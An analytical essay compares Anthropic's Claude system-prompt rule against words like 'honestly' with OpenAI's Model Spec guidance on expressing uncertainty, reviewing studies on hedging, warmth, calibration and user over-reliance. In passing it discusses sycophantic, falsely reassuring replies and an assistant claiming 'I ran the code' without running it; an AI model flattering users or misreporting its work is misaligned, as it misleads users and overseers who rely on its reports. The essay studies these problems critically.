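### Anthropic's rule against "honestly"

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* notes that these prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. So a rule in these prompts affects only some of Claude's users.

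In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", but gave no reason. Anthropic later removed the rule, then restored it.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Rule against the three words | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Yes | None |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | No | — |
| Fable 5 | June | No | — |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | The words "come off as disingenuous" |
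| Opus 5 | 9 November | Yes | The same |

A gap in the table doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic changed its mind. It may have trained Opus 4.7 to use the words less, which would have made the instruction unnecessary. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published prompts are also incomplete. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a feature its published prompt doesn't mention, it described extra blocks of instructions the app adds for particular tools.

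### Why Anthropic objects to the words

The reason first appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which states that Claude is "honest by default" and can make its point directly "rather than trying to convince the person" with words that signal credibility. Anthropic therefore recognises that these words are an attempt to persuade, but it objects that they make Claude sound insincere, which is almost the opposite of worrying that they persuade people too well.

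If Anthropic is right about how readers react, removing the words should make Claude's answers more believable, including the wrong ones, which could slightly increase over-reliance. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiment, however, including "I've got to be honest, though" in a television review made the reviewer more credible. If readers react to Claude's answers the same way, removing the words should make the answers less believable and could slightly reduce over-reliance.

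Anthropic's reasoning resembles the argument from Grice's maxim of quantity. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a similar principle about writing in general: "Every word in Claude's response should mean something different and additive."

Of the three words, "honestly" usually signals the speaker's sincerity, while "straightforward" often describes the question. A user who reads "This is a straightforward tax question" may conclude that she needn't check the answer, which makes the word closer to a confidence phrase. "Genuinely" can also just mean "really", and a rule against the word covers that harmless use too. Anthropic used it that way in the Opus 4.7 prompt, which tells Claude to ask for more information before starting only if a request is "genuinely unanswerable" without it.

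In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to write "the way a knowledgeable person would talk" and to avoid putting made-up terms in scare quotes, setting off asides with dashes, and using clichés like "honest caveat" and "worth noting". Most of these habits have little to do with credibility, which suggests that Anthropic was mainly trying to make Claude's writing less mannered.

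The inclusion of "honest caveat" also shows a weakness of banning individual words. A model that avoids "honestly" can signal honesty just as strongly with "honest caveat" or "the honest answer". Anthropic doesn't say whether it added "honest caveat" because Claude had started using it as a substitute.

### A fix for a verbal habit?

In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), the writer Drew Breunig compares the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and calls the rule a "hot fix", a quick repair to software already in use. He suggests that Anthropic either found Claude's overuse of "honestly" hard to remove through training or noticed it too late. Willison describes the rule as a response to "a common complaint about Claude's style".

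Neither of them cites an explanation from Anthropic, but the rule's history supports their interpretation. People's reactions to "honestly" probably didn't change much between February and April, so a rule meant to protect users from over-reliance should have applied to every model. But the words a model overuses can change with each round of training, so it would make sense for Anthropic to drop a rule about a verbal habit when a new model didn't have the habit, and to restore the rule when a later model did.

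Breunig proposed checking whether the rule was kept for the next generation of models. The November prompt for Opus 5 doesn't settle this, because that model was already available when he wrote. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be a better test.

Breunig also noticed that Anthropic had deleted a passage about over-reliance from the Fable 5.1 prompt. The Fable 5 prompt said that Claude "does not want to foster over-reliance on Claude or encourage continued engagement". It told Claude to recognise when people needed other sources of support, and never to ask them to keep talking or thank them merely for reaching out. Breunig's most charitable guess is that Anthropic deleted the passage because it made conversations end too abruptly, and his least charitable is that it made people use Claude less.

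The deleted passage was about depending on Claude for company and emotional support. That is a different problem from accepting wrong answers, and either can happen without the other, so the deletion isn't evidence that Anthropic had stopped caring whether users' beliefs are accurate. The Fable 5.1 prompt keeps a related rule that Claude shouldn't ask users to stay when they want to end a conversation.

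### Warm tone, short caveats

In the prompts for Opus 4.7, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude to use "a warm tone" and treat people with kindness, but still be willing to disagree, constructively and with the person's interests in mind. A similar prompt in the *FIGS* study, which allowed warmth but stressed accuracy, reduced sycophancy. But those results came from a different prompt and four particular assistants, so they don't show that Anthropic's wording works.

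The Opus 4.7 prompt also allowed Claude to use emojis only if the user asked for them or had just used one. Emojis were part of the warm style in Yazan and colleagues' experiments. The instructions on tone for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 don't mention emojis.

All three prompts tell Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief, so that most of the reply is about the main answer. This instruction may affect over-reliance more than the rule about three words. A short hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can satisfy it. However, a model that left hedges out because of it would remove the kind of wording that reduced over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

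On legal and financial questions, Anthropic asks Claude to give people the facts they need to decide for themselves "rather than confident recommendations", and to mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. That reminder is a general warning, not a hedge on a particular answer.

The Opus 5 prompt goes further on over-the-counter medicines for children. When asked about one, Claude should search for the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it shouldn't give a dose from memory, and should direct the person to the packaging, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic explains that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. The rule directly addresses the risk of a wrong answer by barring Claude from giving unchecked doses.

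### OpenAI's guidance on expressing uncertainty

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Unlike a system prompt, it is read mainly by people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains and tests its models against the document, which usually describes behaviour OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months.

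In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) advises models, as a rule of thumb, to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It also asks them to be more explicit when they are less sure or when a mistake would be more serious. For example, a model may not need to mention a small doubt about which of two films is longer, but it should mention an equally small doubt about whether two medicines are safe together, because that doubt should make the user check with a pharmacist.

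The section also ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A model can't simply choose from this list, because it replies without confirmation that its answer is right. It can only answer plainly, hedge or decline. Hedging is slightly worse than answering plainly if the answer is right, and better if it is wrong. The best choice therefore depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much each outcome matters.

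OpenAI gives no numbers, but invented ones show how the ranking could work. Suppose a confident answer scores 10 points if it is right and −15 if it is wrong, a hedged answer scores 8 if right and −5 if wrong, and saying "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, a confident answer scores 10p − 15(1 − p) on average and a hedged one scores 8p − 5(1 − p). The confident answer scores higher if p is above about 83%. If p is below about 38%, even a hedged answer has a negative average score, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

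If mistakes are more serious, a hedged wrong answer might lose 15 points and a confident one 65. The model should then answer confidently only if it is at least 96% likely to be right, and decline to answer below about 65%. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a model that is 90% sure should answer plainly in the first and hedge in the second.

The guidance only works if the model can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. The uncertainty measure in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game was barely better than chance at identifying errors, so a model that relied on it to follow the guidance would often have hedged correct answers and left incorrect ones unhedged.

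Unless a user asks for percentages, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I don't know", "I think" or "If my sources are correct". The last is the most informative, because it shows the user what to check. "I think" is more ambiguous, because it can signal either an opinion or uncertainty, but OpenAI tries to avoid confusion by telling models to present opinions as subjective rather than uncertain.

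### How this differs from banning words

Most of the Model Spec's guidance comes with example replies, which show that OpenAI judges wording by whether it fits the information the model has. The last example below comes from a section on lying.

| The user asks | Reply that OpenAI accepts | Reply that OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| For the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a code that a computer calculates from the word) | Says it isn't sure and recommends a tool | Gives the wrong code, with or without "I believe" |
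| How many species of large animals died out in the last ice age | "over 100", or a range of 100 to 150 | 127 |
| Why one company wants to buy another | Gives reported and possible reasons, and adds that neither company has confirmed them | States a reason as fact, or says only that it's hard to know |
| Whether his girlfriend will forgive him for cheating | Sympathises, but says it can't predict her response | "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" |

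A ban on confidence phrases would rule out only the last of the rejected replies. The figure of 127 species has no such phrase attached, but it is precise enough to suggest that somebody counted. The wrong code in the first row is stated plainly, with no hedge, and OpenAI considers it worse than the same code introduced with "I believe". OpenAI therefore treats an unhedged answer as a confident one, as readers tend to do.

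OpenAI also accepts strong wording when there is little to doubt. For example, a model may begin its answer with "Absolutely!" when someone asks whether it's okay to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI counts unnecessary hedging as a mistake, as the company takeover example shows. Under Anthropic's rule, by contrast, Claude should avoid "honestly" whether its answer is right or wrong.

A rule about specific words is much easier to check than a rule about when to hedge. A program can search a million replies for "honestly" in seconds, but checking whether a model hedged when it should have requires knowing how likely the model was to be right and what the user might have done with the answer.

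The forgiveness example also separates warmth from false reassurance. The reply that OpenAI accepts begins with sympathy and offers to talk further. OpenAI rejects the other reply because the model "decides to lie to reduce the user's anxiety". The section on sycophancy allows a model to empathise with someone's view as long as it doesn't change the facts to agree with them.

OpenAI gives these rules different levels of authority. The rules on lying and sycophancy apply unless someone with enough authority explicitly overrides them. The rule on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, which the context of a conversation can override without an explicit instruction. For example, if a user keeps asking for quick, blunt answers, a model might reasonably hedge less. It still shouldn't mislead the user about how much it knows, because OpenAI also tells models, in the section on lying, to be open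 about their confidence.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can add their own word bans. In one example in the Model Spec, a developer tells the model never to use the word "delve".

### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should respond to false premises.

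A bigger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company organised the document around five values because models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The revision also removed a lot of detailed guidance on style, amounting to most of the style rules according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

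The 2025 wording on hedges and percentages may therefore be out of date, although the general commitment to being truthful about uncertainty remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves it unclear what a model should do in difficult cases. That would be a particular problem for uncertainty, where the difficulty is deciding how much doubt to mention.

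OpenAI also adjusts its models' style between revisions, often for reasons unrelated to over-reliance. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", because both could interrupt the flow of conversation. It said the changes came from user feedback. The update might make people a little more careful by making the wording less declarative, but less careful by removing caveats. It also made the model's answers more accurate, so people would have fewer mistakes to accept.

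ChatGPT's settings let users choose how warm its replies are and how often they include emojis, so two people may receive the same answer in different styles.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the Model Spec is Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means admitting uncertainty where relevant and not expressing more or less confidence than it has. By this standard, Claude can say "I'm certain" when it has good grounds for certainty, and it should not hedge needlessly.

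The constitution also tells Claude not to manipulate people. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it shouldn't use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Adding "honestly" to a shaky answer to make it more convincing would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Using the word out of habit is different because Claude isn't trying to exploit anyone, even if the effect on the reader is the same.

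The constitution addresses over-reliance fairly directly, unlike the rule about three words. It accepts that people can depend on sources they can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to how reliable it is. A phrase that made people accept right and wrong answers alike would fail that test, even if it improved their average accuracy.

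Anthropic therefore has a reason to limit credibility-signalling phrases that have this effect, but it isn't the reason it gives for avoiding "honestly".

### Do the rules change anything?

OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Model Spec by scoring their replies to a wide range of scenarios. It reports that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. A small part of the improvement over older models comes from judging those models against rules that OpenAI wrote later.

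These figures cover everything from conflicting instructions to tone, so a model could have a high overall score and still hedge badly. They also measure only what models write. Even if a model followed the uncertainty guidance perfectly, users might ignore its hedges or reject too many right answers because of them.

Anthropic gives no figures on how often Claude used the three words before or after the rule. Outside researchers could measure this through the API, where the published prompts don't apply, by sending Claude the same few thousand questions with and without the sentence about "honestly". They could then count the three words and likely substitutes such as "the honest answer". If the questions had known answers, they could also check whether the sentence changed how often Claude was right. To learn whether it changed how many wrong answers people accepted, they would need to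 show both sets of replies to users.

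## Should style guidelines restrict these phrases? The argument premise by premise

Someone who wants style guidelines to restrict credibility-signalling phrases could argue like this:

1. The phrase is about as common in wrong answers as in right ones.
2. Users act as if it were a sign that the answer is right.
3. It therefore makes them accept more wrong answers, which does more harm than any extra acceptance of right answers does good.
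4. A rule would remove this effect, and not just the word.
5. The rule would do more good than harm overall.

A premise can be true of one kind of phrase and false of another, so a developer might have good reason to restrict "honestly" but not "definitely".

### Does the phrase track correctness?

Nobody seems to have published data on how often assistants write "honestly" in right answers compared with wrong ones. There is little reason to expect a difference on factual questions, because an assistant can be sincere and mistaken. It is less clear whether the word is informative in feedback. If an assistant used "honestly" mainly before criticism, the word would help users identify replies that weren't flattery, and a ban would remove that information. But this pattern might not last, because if raters preferred feedback that contained "honestly", training on their choices could lead the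 assistant to use it with praise as well.

There is more evidence on confidence wording, though most of it concerns hedges. For *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, with instructions to hedge when uncertain. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by collecting more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each phrase, such as "I think".

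These averages were close together and shifted from one dataset to another. For most models, the ranking of phrases was fairly consistent across datasets, but largely because it included sentences with no hedge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.86 with these sentences and 0.39 without them. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses.

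A model can also be confident and wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* compared wording with accuracy and found that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The first premise is therefore nearly true of confidence wording in the models tested so far, but better training could make it false.

One fair objection to the premise is that warmth isn't supposed to track correctness, so its failure to do so is no reason to restrict it. But this only helps if users don't treat warmth as a reason to trust an answer. In some assistants, warmth could even be a sign that an answer is more likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, warmth training raised error rates most when users were sad, which is also when a warm reply is most likely.

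### Do users act as if it did?

A phrase can influence users even if they don't believe it signals accuracy. Few of Yazan and colleagues' participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth, but those who used the warm version accepted more wrong answers. This somewhat supports the second premise in the case of warmth, although it comes from one experiment with a wide margin of error.

The evidence on confidence phrases is mixed. People follow confident human advisers, and Park and colleagues found that confident wording made readers report fewer errors. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players relied on replies with "I'm certain" barely more than on plain replies. But the game left little room for an increase, so this result is only weak evidence that confidence phrases are harmless.

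Even the direction of the effect is unknown for "honestly", because the television-review experiment and Grice's maxims suggest opposite effects. If users are suspicious of the word, the second premise is false.

### Does it do more harm than good?

In the earlier invented example, a phrase raised acceptance by five points for right answers and eight for wrong ones. In 2,000 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, that phrase would leave users right on 45 more questions and wrong on eight more. It would do more harm than good only if each extra mistake did more than 5.6 times as much harm as each extra right answer did good. That is unlikely for film trivia but quite likely for drug doses, so a rule limited to high-stakes subjects would be easier to defend than a general one.

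The problem may persist as models improve because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue in their review of over-reliance, more capable systems make errors that are harder to detect. But this added difficulty could offset only part of the improvement. If an assistant's errors fell from 200 to 100 per 1,000 answers while the share that users accepted rose from 60% to 80%, the number of accepted errors would still fall from 120 to 80.

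They also answer the objection that there is too little evidence of harm. They argue that the evidence is limited partly because researchers lack good ways to measure over-reliance on language models, and that waiting for more is risky because some harms, such as the loss of skills, develop slowly. This is a good reason to start measuring over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether deleting "honestly" would reduce it or increase it.

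The third premise is unproven for all three kinds of phrase. For warmth, the only direct experiment found similar increases in the odds that users accepted right and wrong answers. For sincerity and confidence phrases, researchers haven't compared how often users accept right and wrong answers with and without the phrases.

### Would a rule remove the effect or only the word?

A rule can't work unless models follow it. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked four models to write essays without em dashes or formatting such as headings and bullet points. Em dashes per 1,000 words fell from 8.46 to none for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.75 to none for GPT-5.4, and from 11.51 to 3.86 for the older GPT-4.1. Avoiding a punctuation mark may be easier or harder than avoiding a word, but the results suggest that some models can drop a habit completely when told to.

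Models are more likely to use a forbidden word when it is the obvious answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model broke the rule in 5% of attempts when it was unlikely to use the word anyway, and in 44% when it would almost certainly have used it. Naming the forbidden word sometimes made the model more likely to use it. "Honestly" is never the only possible answer to a question, so a ban on it should be easier to follow than a ban on "Paris".

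Developers can also train a model to stop using a phrase. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes software that detects banned phrases as a model writes. When one appears, the software goes back to the start of the phrase and chooses other words that fit. Training then makes those alternatives more likely. In a 12-billion-parameter model, this removed 83–92% of the banned phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of its original score.

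But a replacement phrase may have the same effect as the original. The model had a habit of naming characters "Elara", which using other names fixes, but replacing "honestly" with "frankly" leaves the credibility signal in place.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports that the developers of Lita, an AI companion, told it not to write poetically and gave it a list of forbidden expressions. Lita mostly avoided the listed words, but 18.2% of the messages it initiated still contained words related to sound, compared with 3.5% of the messages people sent. Lita's messages were about twice as long, which explains only part of the gap, so Lita kept some of the style the list was meant to prevent.

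Models can also convey an idea without its usual words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on an Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related words. With instructions alone, 72–97% of the models' descriptions followed the rules. When software blocked the forbidden words, forcing the models to paraphrase, other models in most cases guessed the word more easily than from descriptions written under instructions alone. However, the task in Taboo is to get the idea across, which is not a model's task under a style rule.

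Some of the meaning may remain even without that goal. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati told Llama 3.1 8B not to mention certain concepts. Explicit mentions fell from 10% to zero, but the text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text written without any instruction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

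None of these studies tested sincerity phrases, but their findings suggest how to write a rule about such phrases. "Don't vouch for your own honesty" would cover "frankly" and "the honest answer", which a ban on "honestly" would miss. If a rule banned confidence phrases, assistants would most likely use plain assertions instead, which readers may find just as confident. A rule against "Great question!" wouldn't change the rest of a warm reply or correct any errors that came from training the model to be warm.

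### What would a rule cost?

Users would lose very little from a rule against assistants vouching for their own honesty. Criticism could sound harsher, since people use "to be honest" to soften bad news, but "I'm afraid" also softens it without vouching for anything. With so little to lose, even weak evidence of a benefit could justify the rule. However, if users distrust the word "honest", removing it could increase over-reliance, so the small loss isn't enough to justify the rule.

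Restricting confidence phrases could do more harm than restricting other credibility-signalling phrases. If a user describes the symptoms of a stroke, "You should definitely call an ambulance" may be the right reply, and weaker wording might make her hesitate. A ban on "definitely" would apply equally to this reply and to a guess about a museum's opening hours. The harm depends on how often strong wording is justified, so it will grow as models become more accurate.

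Users lose the most when guidelines restrict warmth, because many of them value it for its own sake. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may stop reading a cold reply, even if it is accurate. A developer may also get most of the benefit of a restriction by using a prompt like the one in *FIGS* that stressed accuracy but allowed warmth.

### An argument that needs no evidence of harm

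Another argument for restriction doesn't depend on how many wrong answers people accept. If a vitamin seller wears a white coat to gain trust he hasn't earned, we can object even if the vitamins work. Similarly, an assistant should try to change people's beliefs only by giving them evidence and good reasons. "Honestly" is neither, so an assistant shouldn't use it to win belief.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI accept something like this principle. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company won't allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, although that commitment seems aimed at much more serious abuses than the use of a word like "honestly".

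The seller put on the coat deliberately, but an assistant may write "honestly" only because training made it a habit. We could hold the developer responsible instead. A developer that knows a phrase persuades users without giving them a reason, and keeps it because users like it, is in much the same position as the seller. But this version of the argument needs evidence that the phrase persuades users. The argument doesn't need proof of harm, but it does need evidence of either an intention to persuade or an actual influence.

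Another objection is that tone is part of ordinary communication. Nobody would call a nurse's calm voice manipulation, even though it isn't evidence that an injection is safe. A plausible reply is that the voice helps a frightened patient listen to the reasons, while a white coat takes the place of reasons. Most warm wording is like the nurse's voice, but "You can trust me, because I care about you" before a drug dose is more like the coat, because it stands in for evidence that the dose is right.

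Users may also want a warm assistant, and refusing them one would be paternalistic. OpenAI tries to avoid paternalism by letting users and context override as many of its instructions as possible. But a user who asks for a friendly tone hasn't asked to become easier to mislead. OpenAI sets a similar limit in its own products, where personalization can change the guidelines but not the rules above them. If further research confirmed that warmth increases over-reliance, a developer could tell users this when they choose a tone, so that their consent is better informed.

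The most difficult objection is that a plain assertion, such as "The museum closes at six", also invites belief without giving evidence, and readers take it as confident. If the principle forbids "honestly", it seems to forbid nearly every ordinary statement too. A defender could reply that people reasonably rely on what others tell them, as long as the speaker is in a position to know. The principle then becomes that an assistant shouldn't sound surer than it has grounds to be.

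This weaker principle permits "I'm certain" when the assistant has good grounds for certainty, and it rules out some plain assertions. It supports matching confidence to accuracy more than banning words. It applies less to "honestly", which speakers use to vouch for their sincerity rather than their knowledge of the facts.

### Four rules applied to one reply

Suppose a user's program miscounts the days between two dates because it ignores leap years. An assistant rewrites the program and tests it on dates in 2023 and 2024, and it passes. But the new version treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it will wrongly count 2100 as one. On similar tasks, the assistant's fixes are right 80% of the time.

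The table shows how four rules could change its reply.

| Rule | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| No rule | What a maddening bug! Honestly, this version definitely handles leap years. |
| Banned words, including "honestly" and "definitely" | What a maddening bug! This version handles leap years. |
| Confidence wording must match measured accuracy | What a maddening bug! Honestly, this version probably handles leap years. |
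| Every assurance must be replaced by its ground | What a maddening bug! I ran this version on dates in 2023 and 2024, and it counted the days correctly. |
| The user chooses the tone (here, neutral) | Honestly, this version definitely handles leap years. |

A wrong reply is still wrong under the banned-word list, and it probably sounds about as sure as before. The list's main advantage is that it is easy to check.

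A user who reads "probably" learns that the fix may not work, but not where it might fail. The 80% figure is also an average over many tasks, and this one may be harder than most. Readers also disagree about what such words mean. If one takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%, no single word will suit both. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a phrase by a range of probabilities that readers might attach to it, instead of a single number.

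Of the four rules, only stating the basis for a claim reveals the gap in the testing. A programmer who knows about century years could see that the assistant hadn't tried one, though a beginner might not. This rule also has the best experimental support. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, adding sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

But the grounds an assistant gives for a claim have to be true. If it writes "I ran the code" without running it, it has replaced a vague assurance with a false report, which is worse. A developer can catch this by comparing the claim with a record of the tools the assistant used. When an assistant answers from memory, it may have no grounds that the user could check, so it would have to look for a source or say that it hasn't checked.

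The tone setting removes only the sympathy and leaves "honestly" and "definitely" in place. It lets people choose the tone they prefer, but it doesn't correct false certainty. A developer could combine it with the other rules, for example by requiring replies to give grounds where they exist and use calibrated wording where they don't, while letting the user decide how friendly the reply should be.

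### Can models learn to match their wording to their confidence?

A rule that wording must match accuracy is only useful if models can follow it. Training has made clear progress with confidence stated as a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Its reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part subtracted is the Brier score.

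A model does best under this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly that confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average, and one that is 80% likely earns 0.64. An absurd answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would earn nothing.

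After this training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points on the kind of question used in training, compared with 37 points after training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was still large at 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training. Another training method, *ConfTuner* (2025), reduced calibration error by up to 54.7% compared with the best alternative tested, and the improvement carried over to confidence the model expressed only implicitly.

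A model's wording also has to match its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models had persistent trouble with this across many tasks. To address the problem, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), first trained models to give each sentence a number that matched their confidence in it, then had another model rewrite the answer with suitable hedges. The rewriting step can adapt the hedges to a user's preferences without repeating the training.

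The score measured how well the wording matched the model's confidence, with 1 as a perfect match. Two models with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.60 and 0.54 to 0.82 and 0.83, and their answers didn't become less accurate. GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them.

But the researchers estimated confidence from how consistently a model gave the same answer, so wording that perfectly matches a model's confidence can still mislead people about its accuracy. A model that always answered "Asian elephants" to the mirror question in Yazan and colleagues' experiment would score well for saying so firmly, although the right answer is dolphins.

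Yeh and colleagues built a system that estimates how confident a reply sounds and corrects that estimate using the model's past accuracy on questions with known answers. If replies that sound 90% sure are right only 70% of the time, for example, the system looks for a hedge that conveys about 70% confidence and has a model rewrite the reply to use it. This improved calibration by up to 58%. However, language models judged how confident the replies sounded, and human readers might judge them differently.

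Better calibration doesn't guarantee that users will respond well. People in the study by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues judged whether the hedges were natural and helpful, not whether to accept an answer. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, poorly placed hedges made people more cautious without improving their decisions, which is a reason to test calibrated wording on users before requiring it.

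### An experiment to measure the harm

The third premise is the easiest to test directly. Researchers could write a set of right and wrong answers and randomly vary only the phrase. One group would read the plain answers, and others would read them with "Honestly", "I'm certain that" or a warm opening added. A further group could read them with "I'm not sure, but". That hedge has reduced acceptance before, so if it had no effect here, the experiment might not be sensitive enough to detect the effects of the other phrases.

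The study should use questions on which people accept about half of the wrong answers that lack the phrase, so that acceptance has room to rise. Participants should be able to search the web and earn money for correct final answers. The researchers would record whether participants accepted each answer, whether they checked it first, and what final answer they gave. They should measure trust only at the end and leave it out of the main analysis, because the phrase could change trust as well as acceptance.

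Some tasks should involve feedback on the participant's own work, where people are more likely to suspect flattery. For example, a participant could solve a logic puzzle and then read "Honestly, your solution is correct", whether or not it is.

The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the effect. To detect a rise in accepted wrong answers from 50% to 55%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs

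n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

judgements of wrong answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The terms in square brackets measure how much the judgements vary in the two groups. An effect half as large would need about four times as many judgements.

This calculation assumes that every judgement is independent, which would hold if each person judged one wrong answer. If people judge several, each person's judgements will resemble one another, because some people accept nearly every answer and others almost none. The required number of judgements then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With six wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, it doubles to 3,120 judgements per group, which takes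 520 people. The five groups described above would need 2,600 people.

Showing each person every phrase would take fewer participants, because the researchers could compare the same person's responses to different phrases. But seeing one phrase might change how people respond to the others. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seemed to make people also doubt answers without such a phrase.

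Researchers would need more data to show that a phrase makes people worse at spotting errors than to show that it makes them more trusting of everything. They would have to show that acceptance rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. If acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50% to 55% and acceptance of right answers stayed at 85%, each group would need about 2,360 independent judgements of wrong answers and as many of right ones.

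Showing that a phrase is harmless is even harder. If an experiment with 1,560 judgements per group found no difference at all, the true increase could still be as much as 3.5 points. Ruling out an increase of more than two points would take about 4,800 independent judgements per group.
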